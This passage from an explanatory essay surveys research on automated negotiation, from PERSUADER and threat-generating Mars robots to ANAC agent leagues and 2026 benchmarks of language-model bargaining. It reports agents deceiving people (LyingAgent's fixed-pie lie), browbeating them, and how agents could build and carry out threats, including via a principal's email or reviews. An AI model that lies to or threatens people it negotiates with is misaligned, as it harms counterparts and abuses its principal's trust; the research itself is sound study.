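In the mid-1980s Katia Sycara, then publishing as Sycara-Cyranski, built PERSUADER, a program that advises mediators in labour disputes. *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985) describes the program as having no stake in the terms. The program's goal is to move the union and the company towards a contract that both will sign without a strike.

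PERSUADER represents what each side wants as a tree of goals. A company's top goal is higher profit. Lower production costs and higher sales are below it, as ways to raise profit, and more specific goals such as lower wages are below those. Each goal has a weight. If the program has no information about a company, it starts from a typical tree or reuses the tree of a similar company from an earlier negotiation.

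When a party rejects a proposal, PERSUADER searches its memory of past disputes for arguments about the same issue and picks the one that best fits the party's goals and the state of the economy. If the party still refuses, the program uses the party's reasons to correct its model and tries again. In one example, a textile company refuses to let length of service decide who gets promoted and who gets laid off. PERSUADER responds with the argument that such a rule improves morale and so makes the plant more efficient. The company answers that quite a few of its key employees have short service and would be laid off first. PERSUADER then retrieves an earlier case in which the union exempted a few key employees in exchange for extra job protection for its own officers, and the company accepts that arrangement.

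Sycara-Cyranski sorted the arguments into six types, from weakest to strongest:

1. appeals to a general principle, such as a decent standard of living
2. special circumstances, such as dangerous work, that justify departing from what the industry pays
3. what similar companies and unions have agreed to
4. the party's own past behaviour, where it contradicts what the party now says
5. the party's self-interest
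6. threats

Threats come last because people want to achieve their goals, and endangering an important one is the most effective way to move them.

Her examples of this last type fall into different categories under the definitions used here. In one, the mediator tells a union that higher wages would make the company uncompetitive and force layoffs. This is a warning if the layoffs really would be necessary. In another, workers at a food-processing plant say they will leak news of health violations, which is a threat unless they would have gone to the press anyway. A strike is harder to classify because workers who stay at home until they get a better offer are holding out, but they also stop a plant that would otherwise be running, and lose their own wages by doing so.

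In the food plant case, the program's job as mediator is to make the workers' threat more credible by convincing the company that the workers are serious and that similar tactics have hurt stubborn companies before.

Sycara kept developing PERSUADER, and *Dispute Mediation* (Sycara, 1990) tests it on hypothetical labour negotiations. When a party rejects a compromise, the program either improves it or argues for it. Sycara's *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* describes these arguments as a way of changing the parties' utilities until they can accept a compromise. In Nash's theory, by contrast, utilities stay fixed and a threat works by making the disagreement point worse.

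### How a robot picks a threat

PERSUADER argued on behalf of a neutral party. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, equipped self-interested agents with similar arguments. Each agent has desires, a consistent set of current goals, and beliefs, including beliefs about what other agents want. It derives a plan from its goals. It can carry out some steps itself, but others need another agent's help, and it argues about those.

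Their running example is a group of self-interested robots collecting minerals on Mars. One robot has dextrous fingers but has to dig in a badly lit area, so it asks a second robot for the use of its powerful camera. The second robot refuses. The first robot then builds a threat as follows:

1. It assumes that the request conflicts with one of the other robot's goals. Here, helping would take time away from the other robot's own digging.
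2. It looks for a different goal that the other robot cares about more, such as keeping its camera intact.
3. It looks for something it could do to defeat that goal, such as smashing the camera lens.
4. It checks that the other robot would find this credible. If several threats pass, it picks one, and may start with a mild threat and escalate.
5. It repeats the request with the threat attached.

The fourth step is the difficult one. In the logical model, a robot can treat a threat as credible if the threatener values what it is asking for more than what it would lose by carrying out the threat. By that rule, the student should believe the bicycle seller, because she would lose 10 by posting the review and gain $15 if the threat raised her price from $170 to $185.

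But this comparison is wrong, because the $15 is already gone once the student has refused. That is why the threat failed Selten's test in the first section. Kraus and colleagues, who offer their rules only as suggestions, acknowledge that an agent who carries out a threat that also hurts itself after a refusal gains only credibility for next time, and not even that if the other agent has no memory. Against such an opponent, they think the only threats that make sense are "bounded" ones, which Schelling would have called commitments, where the agent has made arrangements in advance that the other side knows about.

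The model also doesn't separate threats from warnings. One of its examples of a threat is again a company that says a pay rise will lead to layoffs, and the rule for generating threats doesn't depend on whether the threatener would have done the harmful thing anyway. Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade later listed warnings as a separate type of argument in *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*.

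### Whether to give in

Kraus and colleagues also wrote a working program, the Automated Negotiation Agent. It starts with a plain request. If the other agent refuses, the program sends its arguments in a fixed order, one at a time because each gives away information. It first cites what other agents have done in the same position, followed by the opponent's own past actions, any promise the opponent has made, and the opponent's self-interest. It then promises a future reward, and it threatens only if this fails.

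The order is roughly the same as PERSUADER's, but Kraus and colleagues also gave a reason to delay the threat. They thought threats have the best immediate effect, but may take a lot of the agent's resources to carry out and stop working if the agent never carries them out. They expected rewards to encourage cooperation in both the short and long run.

An agent that receives a threat calculates a score for giving in:

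score = [(*A* + 1)/(*a* + 1) + 2 × (*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1)] × (*v* + 1)/(*V* + 1)

If the threatened agent complies, *a* is the number of steps in its plan, *b* is the number of those steps that need someone else's help, and *v* is the total value of the goals it will achieve. The capital letters are the same quantities if it refuses. Each is an average of the cases where the threatener does and doesn't carry out the threat, weighted by the share of past threats the threatener has carried out. Steps that need help count double, because persuading another agent takes time and may fail.

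Suppose an agent faces these figures, which are made up for illustration:

| | Complies | Refuses, threat not carried out | Refuses, threat carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in its plan | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Steps that need help | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of goals achieved | 50 | 60 | 40 |

The score is 2.37 if the threatener has never carried out a threat, 3.50 if it has carried out half of its threats, and 5.18 if it has carried out all of them. The agent's designer sets the score at which the agent gives in. The natural threshold is 3, because the formula gives that score when complying and refusing lead to the same results. With that threshold, this agent would give in to anyone who had carried out slightly more than 30% of past threats.

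Kraus and colleagues arrived at the exact formula by trial and error, and it has two weaknesses. It leaves out how much carrying out this particular threat would hurt the threatener. If an agent had always carried out threats that did it little harm, others would therefore also believe it when it made a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. The formula also has no term for the future threats that giving in might invite.

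### One run with four blocks

The published test of the program takes place in Blocks World, a simple simulated environment in which agents move blocks on a table. Each of the two agents can move only two of the four blocks. In the first of two periods, the agents agree about where three of the blocks should go, but Agent 1 wants block B in position 2 and Agent 2 wants it in position 6. Only Agent 1 can move B.

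Agent 2 asks for block B twice, and Agent 1 refuses both times. Agent 2 then promises to move block A, in the second period, to a place where Agent 1 will want it. Agent 1 values that at 25, so it accepts and moves B. When the second period begins, Agent 2 moves A to a different position, which Agent 2 values at 20. It refuses Agent 1's first request to move A again, and keeps its promise only when Agent 1 reminds it. The resulting arrangement is worth 16 to Agent 2.

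Neither agent makes a threat. Kraus and colleagues mention one that Agent 2 could have made, which was to move block D from where Agent 1 wanted it. Agent 1 could not have moved it back. This threat would have been easier to believe than the bicycle seller's review because carrying it out would not have interfered with any of Agent 2's own goals, though Agent 2 would have gained nothing from it either.

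A single run like this can show that the program works. Finding out whether threats get agents better deals would require many negotiations with and without threats, which the published example doesn't include.

### Promises instead of threats

The next big study in this line of work, *Negotiating using rewards* (Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues, 2007), did run such a comparison, but for promises. The researchers call the general approach persuasive negotiation, which covers threats, rewards and appeals. They chose rewards because, they wrote, threats tend to break relationships down and are hard for the other side to assess, since nothing guarantees that an agent will enforce them.

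In one example, a buyer wants a red car, but the seller would rather sell a blue one. The seller promises at least 10% off next year's servicing if the buyer takes the blue car. In the model, a promise like this narrows the range of terms the two sides can discuss in their next negotiation. An agent can also ask for a reward, conceding now in return for a favour later.

Each pair of simulated agents negotiated twice over four issues, but the second negotiation took place only if the first ended in a deal. One group of agents used standard concession tactics like those in the previous section, and a second added promises to these tactics. A third used a new tactic designed around promises, which tried to concede on the issues that mattered more to the other side. Each group had 80 agents, every agent met each of the others 50 times, and the researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

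| Agents | Offers per deal | Encounters ending in a deal | Combined utility per deal | Combined utility per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tactics | 547 | 87% | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Standard tactics with promises | 58 | 99% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Tactic designed around promises | 26 | 100% | 2.02 | 2.02 |

Adding promises to the standard tactics helped mostly by reducing the number of failed negotiations, and hardly improved the deals themselves. The new tactic did improve the deals, and agents using it did as well as opponents that used the standard tactics with promises.

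However, promises didn't protect a modest agent from a demanding one. When Ramchurn and colleagues raised one agent's target above 0.7 and left the other's at 0.5, the demanding agent gained at the other's expense, and the two reached deals just as often.

These results also depend on the promises being binding. The negotiation protocol records every promise so that an institution or arbitrator can check that agents keep them. Without this, promises have much the same problem as threats: an agent would prefer not to keep a promise that has succeeded or carry out a threat that has failed, because doing so would leave it worse off. So the complaint that nobody guarantees the enforcement of threats is partly about the protocol. There is good reason not to build a protocol that records threats and obliges agents to carry them out, because it would make threats as believable as the promises.

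Work on threats continued on a small scale. In *Calculating Rhetorical Arguments Strength and Their Utilization in Dialogues of Persuasive Negotiation*, Morveli-Espinoza (2018) proposed a way to measure the strength of a threat, reward or appeal. In her experiments, agents using it reached more agreements, in fewer rounds and with fewer arguments, than agents using the closest earlier method. In all of these studies, programs persuaded other programs, and the designers had decided in advance what would persuade each program.

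### Anger from a computer

People don't concede by a set formula, but psychologists had already found that an opponent's anger makes them concede more in some negotiations. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004), participants bargained through a computer and received reports of their opponent's mood. They conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one because they used the anger to judge how much the opponent was willing to concede.

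The participants in those experiments thought their opponent was a person, but it was a program. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, tried the same thing with people who knew they were dealing with a computer. The 150 participants, nearly all students, played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones and negotiated the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. The best possible deal earned a participant 760 points, failing to agree earned zero, and points improved their chances in a $100 lottery.

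The computer made the same six offers to everyone. After the participant's first, third and fifth offers it showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either as text or on an animated face. One of the angry messages began "This is a ridiculous offer". The researchers then measured how far each participant's demand fell between the first round and the sixth:

| The computer showed | Participants | Average fall in demand (points) | Standard deviation |
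|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 41 | 150.6 | 152.5 |
| No emotion | 45 | 99.7 | 108.1 |
| Happiness | 40 | 48.3 | 118.3 |

Text and faces worked about equally well. The difference between anger and happiness was statistically significant, but neither emotion differed significantly from no emotion (*p* = 0.159 for anger). So the experiment gives decent evidence that an angry program gets more out of people than a happy one, but only weak evidence that it gets more than a neutral one, which is the comparison a designer would want.

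The table also leaves out 24 participants who reached a deal before the sixth round. De Melo and colleagues dropped them to match the earlier studies, on the grounds that such people were probably not taking the task seriously. This rule would also exclude anyone who gave in early because the computer was angry. Each of the six groups began with at least 24 people, and only 18 were left in the group that got angry text. The group that saw a happy face shrank even more, to 16, so it is hard to tell which way the exclusions biased the results.

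The computer's anger resembled a bluff about its reservation value. It was not a threat, because the computer never said it would do anything. Any participants who concluded that an angry computer had less room to concede were wrong, since its offers followed the same script whatever emotion it showed. No version of the experiment included an explicit threat, so the results don't show whether one would have worked better or worse than anger.

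Anger can also backfire. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* (Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch, 2014) found that when people attached moral significance to what they were negotiating over, an angry face made them concede less and a sad face made them concede more. De Melo and colleagues warned against making agents angry all the time. They cited a study in which people kept conceding in a second negotiation to someone who had been angry in the first, but noted that those people could not choose their counterpart.

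### The first human-agent league

In 2017, ANAC added a league for agents that negotiate with people. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) report how five entries and Pinocchio, a simple agent the organisers supplied as a baseline, performed in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents*. Each agent negotiated once with each of 25 people recruited online, for up to ten minutes. The two sides had four kinds of item to divide, and each got a guaranteed minimum if they failed to agree.

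The people could make offers, show emotions, state their preferences and choose from a fixed list of messages, while the agents could write any message. The agents competed in one contest for points and another for likeability, which the organisers measured by asking people how satisfied they were with the deal, how much they liked the agent and whether they would negotiate with it again.

LyingAgent scored the most points of any entry. It used a tactic negotiation researchers call the fixed-pie lie, pretending to want the same things as the person. It could then "give up" items that were nearly worthless to it and ask for something valuable in return. The bicycle seller would be using this tactic if she claimed to be very fond of the child seat she has no use for, and parted with it only for a higher price. LyingAgent was friendly throughout. It scored 9.64 points more than Pinocchio on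 average, and where the lie worked, people thought the deal was fair when the split was closer to 70/30.

Agent Cena came second, 6.86 points above Pinocchio. The gap between Cena and LyingAgent was not statistically significant. Cena opened by asking for 90% of the total value, conceded slowly until the last three minutes, and tried to browbeat people with tough remarks and displays of negative emotion. Its concession strategy was close to Boulware and might explain its score on its own, so Cena's result is not clear further evidence that anger helps.

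People liked all the entries less than Pinocchio, which made fair offers and showed only positive emotions. The best liked entry was Wotan, which also opened high but conceded faster than Cena and kept its language neutral. It scored 1.18 points below Pinocchio on the seven-point scale, a difference that was only marginally significant with so few participants. People liked Wotan more when it sent more messages, but liked Cena less when it did so. They also liked both agents less when they took a larger share of the points. Only LyingAgent showed no sign of this pattern, presumably because people who believed its lie didn't know how much it was taking.

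These agents lost no points by losing goodwill, because nobody had to deal with them again. Mell and colleagues expected repeated negotiations to change this and thought the scores of agents like Cena and LyingAgent might then plummet. The report on the next league, *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019), was named after the conflict between the two prizes. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) lists repeated negotiation with people as one of the five challenges in the following competition. ANAC's *HUMAINE Technical Documentation* describes a league planned for 2020 in which a person would shop for baking ingredients by speaking aloud to two rival sellers.

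### Why threats stayed rare

By 2017, researchers had known for decades how to program a threat, and there was a competition that let agents write anything they wanted. But the tactics that won points there were lying and aggression, and the main leagues had no explicit threats.

Agents in the main leagues couldn't send messages, so they couldn't make explicit threats. Tjaronchery10Agent probably came closest. It would not concede in its first few sessions, and its opponents had to infer why.

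The human-agent league removed this obstacle, but its agents still had no way of doing harm. Cena could have written that the person would regret refusing, but the worst it could do was not agree, which would leave the person with the guaranteed minimum. Kraus's robots could smash a lens only because their designers had included lenses in the imagined world. Competition organisers had no particular reason to give agents such powers, because they wanted to find out which agents were good at reaching deals.

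Most encounters were also one-off, which removes the main reason to carry out a failed threat when doing so would also hurt the threatener. An opponent that understands this can ignore the threat, but others may still give in. If a bluffing agent had something to threaten people with, it could therefore have done well against some of them in a single ten-minute session, as LyingAgent did with a different kind of bluff.

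The agents built by Kraus and colleagues could exchange threats only because they shared a formal notation for goals and actions, and their users supplied them with initial beliefs about what their opponents wanted. A language model needs neither, because it can write a threat to a stranger in ordinary English and guess from the conversation what the stranger would hate to lose.

An agent's power to do harm depends on what its principal lets it do, not on the model. An agent that can only send offers through a marketplace is in the same position as Cena, while one that can also post reviews or send emails from its principal's account could carry out the bicycle seller's threat. Whether an agent has a reputation to protect also depends on how people use it, particularly whether it keeps the same name from one deal to the next and whether its counterparts remember it.

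Language models also make it possible to threaten the agent itself. Nobody could threaten HardHeaded or the formula that set the freight broker's prices, because neither could receive a message. A language model that sets its own price processes the other side's messages before making an offer.

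## How language models give ground in bargaining tests

In the freight broker's system, a language model wrote the messages and a formula set the prices. In most bargaining tests of 2025 and 2026, the model does both, so researchers can see how it concedes without a preset concession curve. The tests usually pair two models, which makes the results hard to interpret, because a model that gets a good price may have bargained well or faced an opponent that gave in easily.

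*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that replaces the opponent with a program whose rules the researchers wrote.

### A counterpart made of formulas

A language model and a programmed counterpart bargain over a single price for at most ten rounds. The model plays the buyer in half the episodes and the seller in the other half. On each turn, it can offer a price with a message, accept the counterpart's last price, or end the talks. The counterpart has three hidden traits: a reservation value, a degree of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Another language model, GPT-5.2, puts the counterpart's moves into words but doesn't influence them.

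To make a new offer, the counterpart moves part of the way from its last price to its reservation value. Leaving out some random noise, the fraction is

fraction = *s* − *c* × *m*

Here *s* depends on the counterpart's urgency and stance, and *m* is the model's average concession over its last few offers, as a share of the permitted price range. The constant *c* measures how strongly the counterpart exploits such concessions, and ranges from 0.30 for the mildest counterpart to 2.60 for the harshest.

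Suppose a language model plays the student, and permitted prices run from $100 to $300. The model has raised its offer by $20 each time, which is a tenth of the $200 range, so *m* is 0.1. The seller is asking $220 and would accept as little as $120. The model's concessions reduce her next one by up to $26 if she is the harshest type of seller, and by $3 if she is the mildest.

Firmness makes a conciliatory counterpart more likely to accept an offer and an aggressive one less likely. The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its reservation value. The chance that it accepts any other price rises with the value of the offer, its own urgency and the approach of the deadline. A model counts as firm if its last concession was less than 10% of the permitted range. Where the chance of acceptance would otherwise be 50%, firmness raises it to 60% with a typical conciliatory counterpart, but lowers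 it to 38% with a mildly reactive aggressive one and to 23% with the harshest. The TERMS-Bench website describes the counterpart as rewarding rigidity, which is true only of the conciliatory type.

Each model played 1,800 episodes. In a third of them, the two sides' reservation values did not overlap, so the right result was no deal. Some counterparts sent messages that reflected their real stance, and others stayed noncommittal. Adversarial counterparts, which were aggressive in 80% of cases, sent messages meant to pressure the model.

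### Thirteen models and three simple rules

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran three agents that concede a fixed share of the remaining distance to their reservation value with every offer. An agent that starts $100 from its reservation value and concedes 30% each time is $4 away after nine concessions, while one that concedes 1% is still $91 away.

The table covers the episodes in which a deal was possible. The first column of figures gives the share of the available gain that each agent captured, counting an impasse as zero. In the bicycle sale, with $100 to divide, 69% would be $69.

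| Agent | Share of gain captured | Deals reached | Share captured when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
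| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 60.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 53.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| *Concedes 30%* | 38.7% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| *Concedes 10%* | 29.0% | 94.5% | 30.7% |
| *Concedes 1%* | 27.3% | 92.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 36.3% |

Twelve of the thirteen models did much better than any of the three fixed rules. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did worse than all three rules, mainly because it failed to reach a deal in almost half of the episodes. The other models reached deals at nearly the same rate but differed in the terms they agreed to. Doubao nearly always reached an agreement but kept little more than half of the gain.

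This is decent evidence that recent models bargain with some skill, but the three rules are weak baselines. None of them responds to what the counterpart does or resembles HardHeaded or MiCRO. The rule that conceded fastest did best, even though the researchers had built the counterpart to exploit fast concessions. An agent that barely moves from an unacceptable opening price can reach a deal only if the counterpart concedes enough, which it probably doesn't within ten rounds.

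Zhang and colleagues also calculated the best possible strategy for an agent that knows the counterpart's formulas but not its hidden traits. The top models earned about 77% as much as that strategy would. These figures imply that the best strategy takes roughly 90% of the gain, which few human sellers would accept. A high score therefore shows skill against these formulas, but that skill may not carry over to opponents who resent a lopsided split.

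Two of the rules affect what the results can show about hard bargaining. First, the counterpart can walk away only from the fifth round on, and only if the price is beyond its reservation value. A model that insists on a harsh but acceptable price therefore risks running out of time, but it can't drive the counterpart away. Second, an agent can't retract a concession. This prevents a mistake that the language model in the freight tests often made when it bargained without the formula. It also rules out one way of applying pressure, since a seller can't announce that her price will rise by $10 with every refusal.

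The ranking will not last, because developers release new versions every few months and scores can change between versions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the version it replaced, and GPT-5.5 scored well above GPT-5.4. The order was fairly stable across settings, though, with a correlation of 0.90 when the researchers gave eleven of the models real products and price histories from Amazon.

### Paying for the counterpart's tone

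Because the formulas set the counterpart's prices, the researchers could change its messages without changing how it bargained. They compared counterparts whose messages revealed their real stance with counterparts that followed the same formulas but did not reveal it. All thirteen models did worse when the stance was revealed, by between 1 and 6 percentage points of the gain, even though a negotiator with more information should do at least as well as one with less. For nine of the models, the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

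Zhang and colleagues think a friendly tone led the models to concede too much and a pressing tone made them handle the talks badly. Most models gained least from the adversarial counterpart, but it used harsher formulas as well as harsher words, so that result is weak evidence about words alone. The comparison between open and guarded counterparts shows more clearly that messages can change what a model gives away even when the sender gives up nothing by sending them. None of the messages was a threat, since the counterpart could do nothing worse than refuse a deal. The effect of the messages was also smaller in the Amazon version, perhaps because a known market price gave the models a firmer reference point.

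Better information about the counterpart did not help the models much. In one experiment, they received exact probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, updated after every round. This closed 1% of the gap to the ideal strategy for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the probabilities than without them.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Information about the other side has more obvious uses when a negotiation covers several issues. If the bicycle seller learns that the student badly wants the child seat, she can ask for more money in return for it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make such trades. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over ten terms of a car deal, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers drew each side's preferences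 at random and, in some conditions, gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other cared about. They ran 100 negotiations per condition.

In the table, 0 is a party's worst acceptable contract and 1 is its ideal one.

| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Impasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
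| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss and the rise in impasses are small enough to be chance. The safe interpretation is that the seller's information helped the buyer without helping the seller.

The models had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues compared the reasoning the model writes before each offer with the true preferences. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of an informed buyer's statements about the seller's priorities were right. The seller moved its offers towards what it believed the buyer wanted and usually asked for nothing in return. Where the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the car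 model or the interior got practically the same price as those who didn't.

As a remedy, the researchers required both sides to name, before every offer, one thing to give and one thing to demand. Among informed agents, impasses rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the most efficient ones available. Each package looked sensible on its own but often clashed with the one the other side had just proposed.

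The Qwen seller made concessions because it had learned what the buyer wanted, whereas the agents in the ANAC leagues responded to the time remaining or to their opponents' offers. A principal who gives such a seller research on the other side may get a worse deal as a result.

### Opening prices and the shape of concessions

In the same 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended heavily on the first price anyone mentioned and little on how much either side cared about money. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it affects people too.

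Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people, using human results from an earlier experiment. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000.

To describe how each side moved, the researchers fitted a curve to its offers:

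offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The function tanh traces an S shape, so this curve can start flat, move quickly and flatten out again. Faratin's formula can't do this, because its pace only ever rises or only ever falls. In the new curve, *d* is the level in the middle of the S, *b* is half of the total movement, *a* sets the speed and *c* the timing. Most of the movement happens within about 1.32/|*a*| turns. Dividing that by the number of turns *T* and subtracting the result from 1 gives a rigidity index:

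rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

A high index means that a party held its position for most of the talks and made its concessions in a short burst. Human buyers had an index of 0.64 over 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-mini had an index of 0.008 and conceded steadily throughout. As sellers, the models were much closer to people, with indexes between 0.56 and 0.74, compared with 0.72 for human sellers.

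People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. The models' median prices were $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano, all in the buyer's favour. Shah and colleagues attribute this to model buyers that anchored at the seller's minimum and model sellers that often revealed their minimum early.

A simpler explanation for part of this is that a buyer that opens at $225,000 may be following its instructions, which name that figure as the target price in the scenario variants where the researchers print them. The human participants also knew nothing of tanh curves or six-turn limits on patience, and they settled at the midpoint with or without conversation. Their settlements may reflect a habit of splitting the difference as much as insight into the other side.

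In one variant, the seller's house is in great demand and there is no hurry to sell. In another, there is a recession and the seller wants to be rid of the house. The seller's minimum is $225,000 in both, but a desperate seller should still expect a worse deal.

| Model on both sides | Median price, seller in demand | Median price, seller desperate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
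| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

Three models reached the same price whether or not the seller was desperate, and o4-mini did better as the desperate seller. When the researchers removed the description of the house and its neighbourhood from the instructions, GPT-4.1-mini's price fell by $7,500 in both variants, though the description should have been irrelevant. Some models also invented outside options, o4-mini most often.

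Shah and colleagues conclude that bargaining ability does not improve with better models. Tests of four small models from one company can't support so broad a claim, and the spread in the TERMS-Bench results is evidence against it.

### Agreeing almost always, but slowly

Firms have begun to use language models to negotiate supply contracts, which fix a quantity as well as a payment. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a standard version of this problem, in which only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations with one another.

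Economists have worked out how perfectly rational parties would play this game. Their solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends Selten's test to private information by also requiring each party to revise its beliefs correctly as it sees the other's moves. Delay costs both sides money, so rational parties agree after only 1.25 rounds on average. They need more than one round only because the buyer has private information.

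The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took an average of 2.98 rounds. Before accounting for delay, they achieved 95.4% of the maximum possible joint gain. Delay then removed between 21% and 34% of that maximum, depending on how patient the researchers assumed the parties to be. This loss is partly an artefact, since a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test. The most capable models took longer than the weakest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75, and used the extra time to find better contracts.

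The models reached agreement far more often than the agents in Renting's rerun of the ANAC league, but some of their agreements lost money for one party. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none. A program that checks each contract for a loss before the model signs it would catch these mistakes.

The buyer's share of the gain depended on which company had made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model was good at finding efficient contracts, but as a seller against other companies' models it kept only 27% of the gain. This is consistent with the car negotiations, where Qwen was also an accommodating seller, although the two studies used different versions of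 Qwen.

The instructions mattered even more. Both agents' prompts stated how much each side would lose by waiting, and these figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain. The principal writes the prompt, so it can tell its agent to act as if it would lose less by waiting than it really would. Liang and Xu see this as a free choice that can raise the principal's profit. But in their experiment, the other side also saw the figure and had no reason to doubt it. Outside the laboratory, the other side may not believe an agent that says it is patient.

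### Business students and a Yale tournament

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, took their scenarios from a negotiation course for business students and compared the models with the students. They started with 326 models and kept 13, after discarding those that couldn't finish a negotiation or agreed to deals when none made sense. The models produced over 25,000 transcripts, and the students took part in 167 sessions, 23 between two students and 144 between a student and a model.

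Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the possible joint gain pairs achieved in a job negotiation with several issues. Pairs of students averaged 0.874. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.754. The researchers then added software that made each model keep track of the other side's interests and plan before each message. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.903 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.860 but made little difference to GPT-5. With the software, no model was significantly worse than the students.

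Different planning tools may explain why this result seems to conflict with the car negotiations, where an enforced plan did not improve efficiency. The car agents had to fill in a form for one trade at a time, while the agents in the job negotiation tracked the other side over the whole conversation and set goals for each round. The joint gain doesn't measure how much each side got, but Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5 matched or beat the students it bargained against, who had recently finished a semester of training.

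In December 2026 a second study from Yale made the news. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes it as a contest between five leading models but names neither the models nor the paper. The study is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which was written mostly by Yale researchers and reports 15,000 negotiations among five models. Several of the PieArena researchers also work at Yale, but PieArena doesn't match the description because it has 13 models, more transcripts and human participants.

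In that tournament every model bargained with every model, as buyer and as seller, over the price of one item. The agents sent binding offers separately from their messages, so it was clear which prices were real offers. The model that captured the largest share of the gain also closed the most deals. It opened far from its own limit and then conceded enough to reach agreement. A cautious model that conceded quickly captured the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals.

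Bergemann and colleagues explain the winner's success as a form of price discrimination. A buyer who starts low and raises its offer gradually gets a bargain from any seller willing to take a low price, and can still reach a deal with the others later. A buyer who jumps straight to a generous offer pays that price even to sellers who would have taken less, which explains its lower share of the gain. Its lower deal rate is more surprising, and may be because it has little left to offer once a seller holds out.

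HardHeaded succeeded in 2011 for a similar reason, but it risked impasse against agents like itself. The Yale tournament did not show this risk for tough openings. Its best model was tough only at the start, and it faced four other models that mostly made concessions.

### Training a model for profit

The models described so far had learned to bargain only as a by-product of their general training, which rewards being helpful and agreeable. Two papers from April 2026 describe models trained specifically to bargain, using reinforcement learning. The model negotiates many times, a program gives each result a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

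Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as a buyer. An untrained copy of the model played the seller, and software stopped it from selling below cost. For an agreed price, the reward was

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The buyer earned 0 for an impasse and −1 for an offer above its budget. In the bicycle sale, with a budget of $220 and a cost of $120, a price of $170 earns 0.5 and a price of $130 earns 0.9. A buyer who could always get $170 would do better on average by insisting on $130 if at least 56% of sellers gave in. The reward thus makes it worth risking frequent impasses, and it excludes what the seller loses when the talks fail.

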